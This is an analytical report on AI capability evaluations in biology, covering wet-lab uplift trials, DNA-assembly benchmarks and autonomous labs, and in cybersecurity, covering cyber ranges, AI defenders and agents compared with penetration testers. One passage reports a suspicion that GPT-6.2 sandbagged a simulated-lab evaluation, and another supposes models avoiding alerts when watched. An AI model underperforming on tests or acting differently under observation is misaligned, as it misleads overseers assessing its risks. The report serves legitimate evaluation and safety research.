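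The pilot was more useful for what the researchers saw people do. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to solve the problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down. Written tests would miss both problems, because a person answering questions has no machine to operate and usually no cells waiting on the bench.

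The laboratory paid for the pilot from its own research funds. OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT, and two of its employees gave technical help. The researchers recommend spending less effort on statistical significance and more on recording where and how AI helps or misleads people. Researchers can use such records to identify possible causes of a result, but they still can't measure the size of the benefit with only a handful of volunteers.

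### Where the cloning task went wrong

By the time of the Active Site trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Cloning was the task in which participants with AI did slightly worse than those without it, even though it depended heavily on decisions they could make at a computer. Before starting the bench work, participants had to work out from DNA sequences which pieces would fit together and which method would join them.

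The original paper made the bench work look like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of those as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (21 per cent) went on to succeed, so it seemed that most people knew what to do but failed to carry it out.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many people recorded as correct had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed which pieces they used. By each person's last attempt, the 77 divide as follows.

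| Outcome of the cloning task | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore had a combination of pieces and method that could have worked. Twelve of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that would have failed even if an expert had carried it out.

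The 41 per cent probably overestimates how well all the participants would have done at the bench. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful or more able, and those who chose wrongly might have failed even with a correct plan. If the other 31 had been given a correct plan and had done equally well, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. If none of the 31 could have done the bench work, the number would have stayed at 12. Rodriguez and colleagues can't tell from the notebooks where in that range the true number lies, so they say only that the success rate could be as high as 41 per cent.

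They attribute part of the trial's low uplift to mistakes by the models. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced plausible answers that were wrong. The original paper also reports that the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. How much this wrong advice reduced uplift also depends on how often people without AI got the same choices wrong. The groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but the notebooks show that those requests are a poor record of what people used.

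The finding also raises doubts about written tests, because Active Site had chosen the models partly for their scores on written cloning problems. A model that does well on those problems can still give poor advice if a participant leaves out a relevant sequence.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes the team found and handle badly written prompts better. They suggest that a future trial could find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but only a trial in which people used those models at the bench could confirm it, since some people would still ignore good advice or be unable to carry it out.

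SecureBio and Active Site both have a stake in this argument. SecureBio develops the Virology Capabilities Test and tests models before their release, work that seems more relevant to real laboratories if novices failed because of advice that can be checked on a computer. Its staff also helped design the original trial. Active Site runs laboratory trials and is looking for partners to support more of them, so it has an interest in showing that computer-based tests are not enough. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the notebook counts don't depend on which kind of test anyone prefers.

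### Asking for the right help

A model may also fall short because people don't know how to use it. Luca Righetti co-authored the trial and works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He points out that the result of such a trial depends on both how capable the model is and how well participants use it. He thinks the trial could therefore underestimate what people might achieve later, once they have more practice or other companies have built better tools around the model.

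The participants averaged 23 prompts a day, though some hardly used the models at all. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a dish of cells might give a model more information than a beginner's description. The four hours of training covered general advice on prompting but included no examples from the study's own tasks.

If poor use of the models was the main problem, heavier users might be expected to do better. For growing cells, the researchers found no clear relationship between success and the amount of text people exchanged with the models or the number of images they uploaded. This is only weak evidence against that explanation. People who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a benefit from asking. The amount of text is also a poor measure of skill, because one precise question can help more than many vague ones.

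Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the researchers think the AI group's disappointment reflected limits of the models and not just the difficulty of the work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how an experienced person holds a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

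The researchers also suggest that novices are worse than experts at recognising wrong answers, which may be why, in other studies, AI seems to help trained scientists more. Better prompting would not fully solve this, because users have to know that something is wrong before they can ask about it.

### Tacit knowledge

Many people's first explanation was tacit knowledge, an idea usually traced to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. Most cyclists, for example, couldn't explain how they keep their balance.

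In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of those he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. The people who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had one. Collins later separated physical skill, which a person has to practise, from knowledge that goes unspoken only because nobody has thought to explain it. An AI model can't practise on a user's behalf, but it may be able to supply the unspoken knowledge if someone has written it down.

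In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, used the history of the Soviet programme and others to argue that tacit knowledge is a barrier to making these weapons. She argued that money, materials and documents were not enough, because the necessary skill belonged to teams that had worked together for a long time. In her account, secrecy and bad management made it hard to build such teams or keep them together. If she is right, a person working alone would still lack this skill even if a chatbot supplied the necessary information.

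Some scientists still think the barrier is substantial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for people without expertise. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper article adds that people can't learn from a textbook alone how to work out why an experiment failed and fix it.

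Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this is false reassurance. They and their colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a weak defence. They also object that "tacit knowledge" is now used for any know-how an experiment requires.

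The Active Site trial provides some evidence for each side. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet, far more than the researchers had expected. AI also seemed to help most with this task and least with cloning, where much of the difficulty lay in reasoning about sequences. If tacit knowledge were the main thing that AI couldn't provide, one would expect roughly the reverse.

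On the other hand, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at cloning or at producing a virus, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. The best evidence in the trial that practical skill remained an obstacle is that 17 people had a workable cloning plan and still didn't succeed. Experienced scientists may also underestimate how hard their work is for beginners. The virologists in the forecasting study thought that 30 per cent of novices would complete the core sequence without AI, more than four times the actual figure. This is a reason to be cautious about judgements based on experience, including those of Jia and colleagues.

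Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker would have to do. If foundational skills are enough, a trial like this one tests many of the relevant abilities, and a determined person could practise for longer than eight weeks. If an attack requires a difficult organism or large-scale production, the trial leaves out much of the problem. Its harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and any of these might have stopped people who succeeded at their assigned tasks.

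Neither laboratory trial tested people who already have the practical skills but lack knowledge of a particular field. The September review suggests that such experts could use AI to bridge gaps between neighbouring disciplines. Righetti calls for trials with them but expects these trials to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than students and success is harder to define when the work is new.

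## AI systems running laboratory tools, in simulation and for real

The novices in the Active Site trial had to carry out a model's advice by hand, and some failed even with a workable plan. Some laboratories now automate part of this work with liquid-handling robots, which follow a program to move measured amounts of liquid between small containers. A language model can write that program.

A test of a model's output can show more when that output is code that controls a laboratory robot. A person given written advice may misread it, correct it or ignore it, but a robot carries out the code as written. An evaluator who checks the amounts and the order of steps in the code is therefore checking part of the real experiment.

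The code controls only part of the experiment. A program can specify the right amount of liquid from a tube that is empty. A person at the bench would probably notice, but a robot without a suitable sensor would carry on. Automation therefore removes some human errors but also removes a way of catching others, and interpreting a successful run requires knowing what people did around the machine.

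### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of three tasks built mainly at SecureBio. In the first, the model designs pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence. The second concerns the screening of DNA orders. In the third, the model writes a program that makes a robot join pieces of DNA. The model works as an agent, meaning it can use software tools and check its work before submitting it. A computer then grades the result.

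For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience. All had at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Between nine and 13 biologists did each task, while each of eight models attempted it ten times. The table shows average scores for the biologists and four of the models, excluding attempts that a model refused.

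| | Designing DNA pieces | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 33% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 100% |

Models did worse on the screening task. But all eight beat the median biologist on every task for which they had a score.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several of the biologists lost marks through programming mistakes, and that an expert would normally design the pieces with dedicated software or by hand instead of writing code. The biologists' low scores therefore don't mean that they were bad at joining DNA. Programming is an irrelevant difficulty if the score is meant to measure knowledge of biology. The comparison is fairer if the claim is about who can operate the robot, because that requires programming.

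Models earned partial credit for each criterion they met, such as choosing the right equipment or calculating the right volumes. A program that met three-quarters of the criteria could still produce no DNA, so GPT-5.4's score of 73 per cent doesn't mean that 73 per cent of its programs would have worked on a real robot.

### Three runs on a real robot

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the team ran some of these programs in June 2025 to find out whether they work. The team used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model that did well on the benchmark and could interpret photographs. The experiment joined harmless DNA from a commercial kit.

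A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, the locations of the materials and the starting concentration of the DNA. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When errors stopped the program from loading, the assistant passed the error messages back, and the model fixed each problem on the first try. The assistant then ran the program without changing it. All three runs produced the intended DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

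Three successes are compatible with a wide range of true success rates. The lower end of the exact two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is the rate p at which three successes in a row would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.29

A method that works 29 per cent of the time could therefore have produced this result with some luck. Raising the lower bound to 90 per cent would take about 35 successes in a row. Even then, the figure would apply only to this model with this kit, robot and kind of assistance. The kit also made the task easier, because one piece of DNA was a positive control, which the manufacturer includes so users can check that the kit works.

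The three successful runs show that a model's code can carry out this procedure on a physical robot as well as in a simulator. They don't show that ABC-Bench scores predict physical success, because the team tested only one model, which never failed and is not among the eight in the published comparison. To find out, the team would also have to run programs from models that scored 50 or 70 per cent and see whether those fail more often.

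Liu and colleagues report that the model did better on the real robot than in simulation. They suspect it didn't always check its program in simulation, although it had the software to do so. In the physical test, the assistant kept returning error messages to the model until the program loaded. Much of the difference may therefore come from this help, and a simulated test without it could underestimate what a patient user would achieve.

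*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), a summary of a talk by Bryce Cai, one of the benchmark's authors, makes the stronger claim that the laboratory work confirmed that "these capabilities translate to real-world applications". Three runs of one procedure don't support so broad a conclusion. SecureBio's own account is more careful, describing the benchmark as covering a "narrow slice" of the abilities needed to obtain and use a dangerous pathogen. It adds that the findings don't show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

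A chemistry system had more trouble when its instructions were run on a physical robot. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs, which uses language models to turn a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that they tested it on five experiments of increasing complexity. The final version's instructions for the first four always loaded successfully, and those for the fifth usually did, but the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments. This may be partly because the robot lacks equipment that the other experiments need. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who counted loaded instructions as successes would have overestimated what AutoLabs and the robot could do together.

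### GPT-5 and 36,000 reactions

People decided which experiment to do in these tests, but GPT-5 decided what to try next in a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. The companies connected the model to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers order through software. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with material extracted from cells instead of in living cells.

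According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, an autonomous lab driven by GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 different reactions on 580 plates. The project's paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method, and increased the amount of protein per litre by 27 per cent. These results are physical measurements, so GPT-5 could not have achieved them just by producing convincing text.

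GPT-5 had far fewer chances to learn than the number of reactions suggests. The work took place in six rounds averaging 6,000 reactions each, so the model could use new results to revise its plans only five times. The total was large because the robots could run many reactions in parallel, and a conventional search program with the same robots might also have found a cheaper recipe.

R&D World reports that GPT-5 analysed data and designed experiments, while Ginkgo's robots mixed the liquids, kept them at the right temperature and took measurements. People still had to prepare the reagents and load and unload the supplies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. People had also built the laboratory, chosen the goal and connected the model to the machines.

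That connection included an automatic check that each design was complete and that the robots could carry it out. OpenAI used the check to block "paper experiments", which look reasonable in writing but can't run on the equipment. The check is sensible in a working laboratory, but it also hides failures that evaluators would want to count, because if GPT-5 often proposed impossible experiments, it would be much less useful to someone without such a filter.

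The team also chose a problem with an easily measured result. The protein glows green, so its brightness quickly shows how much a reaction has produced. In Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says good experiments are usually hard to design and to verify. OpenAI had earlier worked with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on another task with a measurable goal. *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a cloning procedure over several rounds of real experiments. Both projects show that a model can make progress when it gets reliable feedback, but they are weaker evidence about problems where an experiment fails and nobody can tell why.

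### Choosing and operating biological software

Much of the work before an experiment involves specialised software, such as programs that design proteins or predict how they behave. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven leading models could choose and operate such programs.

Many of the models scored around 80 per cent on questions that asked which program performs a given function. All seven did worse on a second set of questions, which described a situation in a biological project and required them to identify the kind of program needed. Refusals and content filters were common on this second set, because Lee and colleagues had deliberately included some risk, but models that answered nearly all the questions also did noticeably worse. Some of the drop may reflect harder subject matter, as the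 two sets contained different questions. Still, the result suggests that a model can correctly identify what a program does but fail to identify when a project needs it.

Lee and colleagues then asked models to operate two programs on small test problems. One predicts how changes in a viral protein could affect recognition by the immune system, and the other designs proteins. The models could often do the tasks, but most weren't perfectly consistent, and their reliability depended on the protein. The failures often came from mishandled data or trouble working without supervision.

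Extra biological information in the prompt did not reliably help. It generally improved results when models redesigned the glowing protein from jellyfish, but many models appeared to do worse on an influenza protein when given more information. Lee and colleagues think the added details did not address the models' mistakes. This matters for predicting risk because models that get better at handling files and data in general could also get better at operating biological software without scoring higher on a biology exam.

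A program that runs correctly may still design something that doesn't work. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of proteins meant to attach to five medical targets, and OpenAI had the proteins tested in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* explains that specialised models helped to supply the chemical sequences and choose the candidates. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results, all of which come from OpenAI. Although all 322 candidates tested had looked good enough on a computer to be made, only 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their target.

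A low success rate can be enough if a laboratory can test many designs. If each design had a 10.9 per cent chance of working, independently of the rest, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.891²⁰). But the chances weren't equal, as one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. Other tasks were easier. When the model redesigned parts of small antibodies that already attached to a target, 70 per cent of the new versions still attached to it. A single success rate for turning computer designs into working proteins would therefore be badly wrong for many tasks.

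*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tested how well models choose the next step in research, using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. (The test is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) Each model received the evidence that scientists had at the time. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. These criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so a model could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice. Models were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it, a pattern similar to RAND's findings.

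### Several weeks of work in a simulated laboratory

Sequitur Research tried to test all these skills together in an evaluation that OpenAI published in the system card for GPT-6.2 on November 17, 2026. According to the passage that Turner quotes, Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance once a run started.

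Large improvements in Sequitur's simulation, unmatched in OpenAI's own tests or SecureBio's, led thezvi to suspect sandbagging. But a model that had become better at long projects, keeping track of samples and recovering from errors would do better in the simulation without knowing any more biology.

OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory and has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. Without one, a large improvement could still leave the model poor at the task, or could make it excellent. Sequitur also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility with several resources to support the model, so the result is more relevant to a person with access to such a laboratory than to someone working in a garage. The whole workflow was simulated, so "handling samples" meant giving the right commands rather than working with physical samples.

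### The failures a simulation needs

Many failures are easy to simulate because they are faults in the instructions. AutoLabs, for example, checks for inconsistent units, wrong delays and mistakes in moving material between plates. Work in a physical laboratory can also fail when the instructions are correct. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, mentions failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of everyday laboratory work. The table lists the main kinds of physical failure that a simulation should include if it is meant to predict performance in a real laboratory.

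| Physical failure | What the simulation has to include |
|---|---|
| A tube is empty, mislabelled or in the wrong place | Contents that differ from the model's records |
| The robot picks up air or leaves liquid behind | Wrong amounts without an error message |
| A reagent has lost strength or cells are unhealthy | Differences between batches and decline over time |
| Something contaminates several samples | Linked failures that may appear days later |
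| An instrument drifts or stops halfway | Plausible false readings and half-finished steps |
| The result is faint, blurred or contradictory | Raw images and measurements instead of a verdict |
| A failed attempt uses up time and materials | Limited supplies and a cost for every repeat |

A simulation should also match how often each failure happens in real laboratories. If reagents go bad in half of all simulated runs but in only one real run out of 50, the simulation rewards a model for diagnosing bad reagents too often. Designers could take the frequencies from the records of working laboratories, then run the same instructions in simulation and in a real laboratory to see whether they fail in the same places, much as roboticists compare simulated and physical robots. The simulation must also hide the cause of each failure. A message that a reagent has expired tests whether the model can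 replace it, but in a real laboratory the model might see only a weak result with half a dozen possible explanations.

A simulation that leaves out most of these failures can still help rule out a capability. If a model can't finish the work when every tube is labeled correctly, it will probably do no better when some are mislabeled. Evaluators would first have to check that it didn't fail because of something a user could easily fix, like the errors that o4-mini-high corrected as soon as the assistant showed them to it. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may not have faced the problems that take up much of a laboratory scientist's time.

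## Simulated networks and real networks

A simulated laboratory has to imitate cells and reagents, but a practice network, or cyber range, can run the same software as a real one. If a model breaks into a database server on a cyber range, the same attack will usually work on any other server with the same software version and settings. Success in a simulation therefore carries over to the real world more directly in computer security than in biology.

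Practice networks differ from real ones mainly in what surrounds the software. A real organisation may employ people who notice intruders and lock them out. Its network may have thousands of machines, most of them useless to an attacker, who doesn't know in advance how they are connected or whether any of them has a flaw. The attacker also has to sort through the activity that employees and customers generate all day. A clumsy attempt can crash a machine or raise an alarm, whereas the tester can reset a practice network after a mistake.

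These omissions usually make a practice network easier to attack, but not always. Real organisations also have weaknesses that range builders did not think to include, such as forgotten servers and reused passwords.

### From questions to cyber ranges

Multiple-choice questions, such as the computer security part of WMDP, are the least like a real attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites results from CAIBench, a collection of security tests, in which language models scored about 70 per cent on measures of knowledge but 20 to 40 per cent on multi-step attacks. The two figures come from different scales, so the size of the gap means little. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) concludes from the same collection that scores on isolated tasks do not reliably predict whether a model can complete a whole operation.

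Capture-the-flag puzzles, which Goemans and colleagues used as stand-ins in their safety case template, require a model to attack working software. But each puzzle machine is guaranteed to contain a deliberately hidden flaw that a solver can find. Ghanem (2025), *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about why the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began to build its own practice networks, lists other weaknesses of puzzles, including their limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring.

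Strong models now solve most of these puzzles. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that success rates rose from 6 per cent to over 75 per cent within 20 months. They also report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent of Cybench, a widely used set, at the first attempt.

People benefited from this progress later than the models' scores would suggest, and then suddenly. RAND gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours to work on a set of puzzles, and gave some of these people chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and people almost never solved the harder puzzles. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a program that lets a model operate a computer. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The person running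 it needed no knowledge of security and did little except restart stalled processes.

A null result from a trial with human participants can therefore go out of date faster in computer security than in biology. A novice with a better chatbot still has to do the laboratory work by hand, but an agent can carry out an entire attack on a computer. The new result has the same weakness as the old one, though, because no one was defending the machines. One agent also used progress that a different model had left on a target, so testers who don't clean up between runs may overestimate the later model.

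In other tests, the model has to write code that exploits a published flaw in a program the tester supplies. The flaws are real, and many real attackers also rely on published flaws in software that nobody has updated. But the model doesn't have to search for a vulnerable program, because the tester has already chosen one. Public descriptions of the flaw may also be in the model's training data.

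Cyber ranges also require a model to move through a network and combine its discoveries. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own errors. It argues that tests of single tasks therefore underestimate the operational risk. But if such tests hide these failures, they should overstate how dangerous a model is, at least when it works alone.

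Published solutions and technical faults can also make scores on ranges misleading. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study, a team of agents captured 19 of the 27 flags on a commercial range with 15 machines. The researchers accepted only 14, because the agents had found published solutions online. Eight of ten runs with an older model ended early because of dropped connections and similar faults, so the low scores from those runs are almost useless for judging the model's ability.

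### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It succeeded on AISI's expert-level puzzles 73 per cent of the time.

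In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval is 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes and 26 to 88 per cent for 6. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, chance alone would put the later one at least this far ahead about 18 per cent of the time. The later version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which strengthens the case for a real improvement.

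With so many steps, a small improvement in reliability can greatly change the result. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that succeeded at 96.3 per cent of steps would complete all 32 in 30 per cent of its attempts. A model that succeeded at 98.4 per cent would complete them all in 60 per cent. Real steps aren't equally hard, but the calculation shows how a model could double its completion rate without learning any new kind of attack.

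People could also easily misinterpret a failure on "Cooling Tower." AISI built the range to test attacks on industrial equipment, and the earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it. But the model got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure was not evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, discussing a later round of AISI's tests, says that a model's failure to finish a range doesn't show whether it lacks the technical skill or can't follow a plan for long enough.

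The scores may also understate what the models could do with more resources. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and performance was still improving at that limit.

In the other direction, AISI warns that its ranges are easier than many real targets. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. The networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

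The lack of defenders could matter a great deal. As an invented example, suppose that a model completes 60 per cent of its attempts on an undefended range, and that each of the 32 steps has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a response that ends the attack. The model would then succeed about 43 per cent of the time, or about 12 per cent if the chance at each step were 5 per cent. The undefended score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which is closer to the truth. Alerts also have no consequences on an undefended range, so a model has no reason to avoid them, and it might trigger fewer alerts if it had evidence that someone was watching.

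Similar scores on a nearly saturated test are weak evidence that two models are equally capable. AISI's suite of shorter tasks, for example, had only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. This weakens the argument, mentioned in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic claimed because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security benchmarks.

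### Adding a defender

AISI's ranges still had no active defenders in July 2026, but other researchers had begun to include them in tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without a defending agent. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini. The defender had administrative access and information about the network's layout.

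| Network | Defence | What the attacker captured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | One machine defended | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | All machines defended | No flags |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | One machine defended | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 machines | All machines defended | No flags |
| Company network | None | 11 of 13 machines |
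| Company network | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines |
| Company network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines |
| Two linked organisations | None | All machines, over several sessions |
| Two linked organisations | Either model | No machines |

The abstract gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0 to 55 per cent, but that range omits the weaker defences in the table. Having a defender did not guarantee protection. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker sooner than Opus 4.6 did, but it left default passwords in place and eventually locked itself out. Even Opus 4.6 only slowed the attacker, from about four hours to twelve, and the attacker still gained control of the central accounts system.

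The complete victories are also less impressive than they look. On the network with 30 machines, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. A hospital or a bank couldn't defend itself this way, because its own staff and customers would lose access too. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an AI defender for office and industrial networks, proposes a measure of resilience that also counts the damage a defence does to the organisation's own work. Some of the perfect scores in the table might be poor by such a measure.

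The comparison for the two linked organisations is uneven because the attacker had much less time when a defender was present. Without a defender, it needed about 48 hours over several sessions to capture everything, and it captured only 3 of 15 machines in its first session of about four hours. The researchers ended the two defended sessions after about seven and five hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. A fairer comparison is therefore between no machines captured with a defender and a few without one. In the session with alias2-mini, most of the protection came from strong passwords and other safeguards already in place at the start.

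Most conditions also had only one or two runs. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, the firm that supplied the last two networks in the table, so they have a commercial interest in replacing undefended ranges. Their experiments still show that a score from an undefended network can't be marked down by a fixed percentage, because the same attacker went from complete success to complete failure on one network but did as well as before on another.

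### Professionals and AI agents on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, which compared ten professional penetration testers with several AI agents on a university's computer science network. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The network had about 8,000 machines that people were using for their ordinary work, and nobody had planted flaws in it.

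The researchers paid each professional $2,000, gave them a student-level account, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They had also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others that investigate different leads at the same time. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the detailed work. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten. A researcher watched every session and could stop it, and the university's IT staff watched the network.

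Participants submitted reports of the flaws they found. Each valid report earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

total score = sum of (complexity + severity) over all valid reports

A critical flaw earned 8 points for severity, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informative finding 1. Participants earned more points for complexity if they exploited the flaw instead of only confirming that it existed.

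| Participant | Reports | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

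The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, and the other outscored five. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early.

The agents made false reports much more often than the professionals did. Two of the better ARTEMIS version's 11 reports were wrong (18 per cent), as were five of the other version's 11 (45 per cent). The ten professionals made only two invalid reports out of 71. In one case ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, a mistake a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make. The scoring formula has no penalty for false reports, so ARTEMIS lost only time through these errors. They would matter more to an organisation whose staff had to check each report, or to an attacker whose failed attempts might raise an alarm.

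Lin and colleagues also ran some of the same agents on Cybench, which makes their study unusually useful for judging whether puzzles can stand in for real networks. GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of the puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a simpler agent. The researchers attribute that difference to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. An evaluator who saw only the puzzle results would have concluded that an attacker's choice of agent hardly mattered.

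The order of the models also changed. With CyAgent, GPT-5 had a higher puzzle score than Claude Sonnet 4, which solved 35 per cent, but Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the network. Each agent had only one scored run on the network, so this reversal could be due to chance. The gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is much larger. A plausible explanation is that an agent is told where to look in a puzzle, but on a large network it has to choose among thousands of machines and keep going for hours. CyAgent declared itself finished in just under two hours.

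A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. The researchers chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave ARTEMIS different amounts of information about them. It found all four at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, rather than exploiting it. Puzzles mostly test exploitation, so they leave out the step that limited ARTEMIS most.

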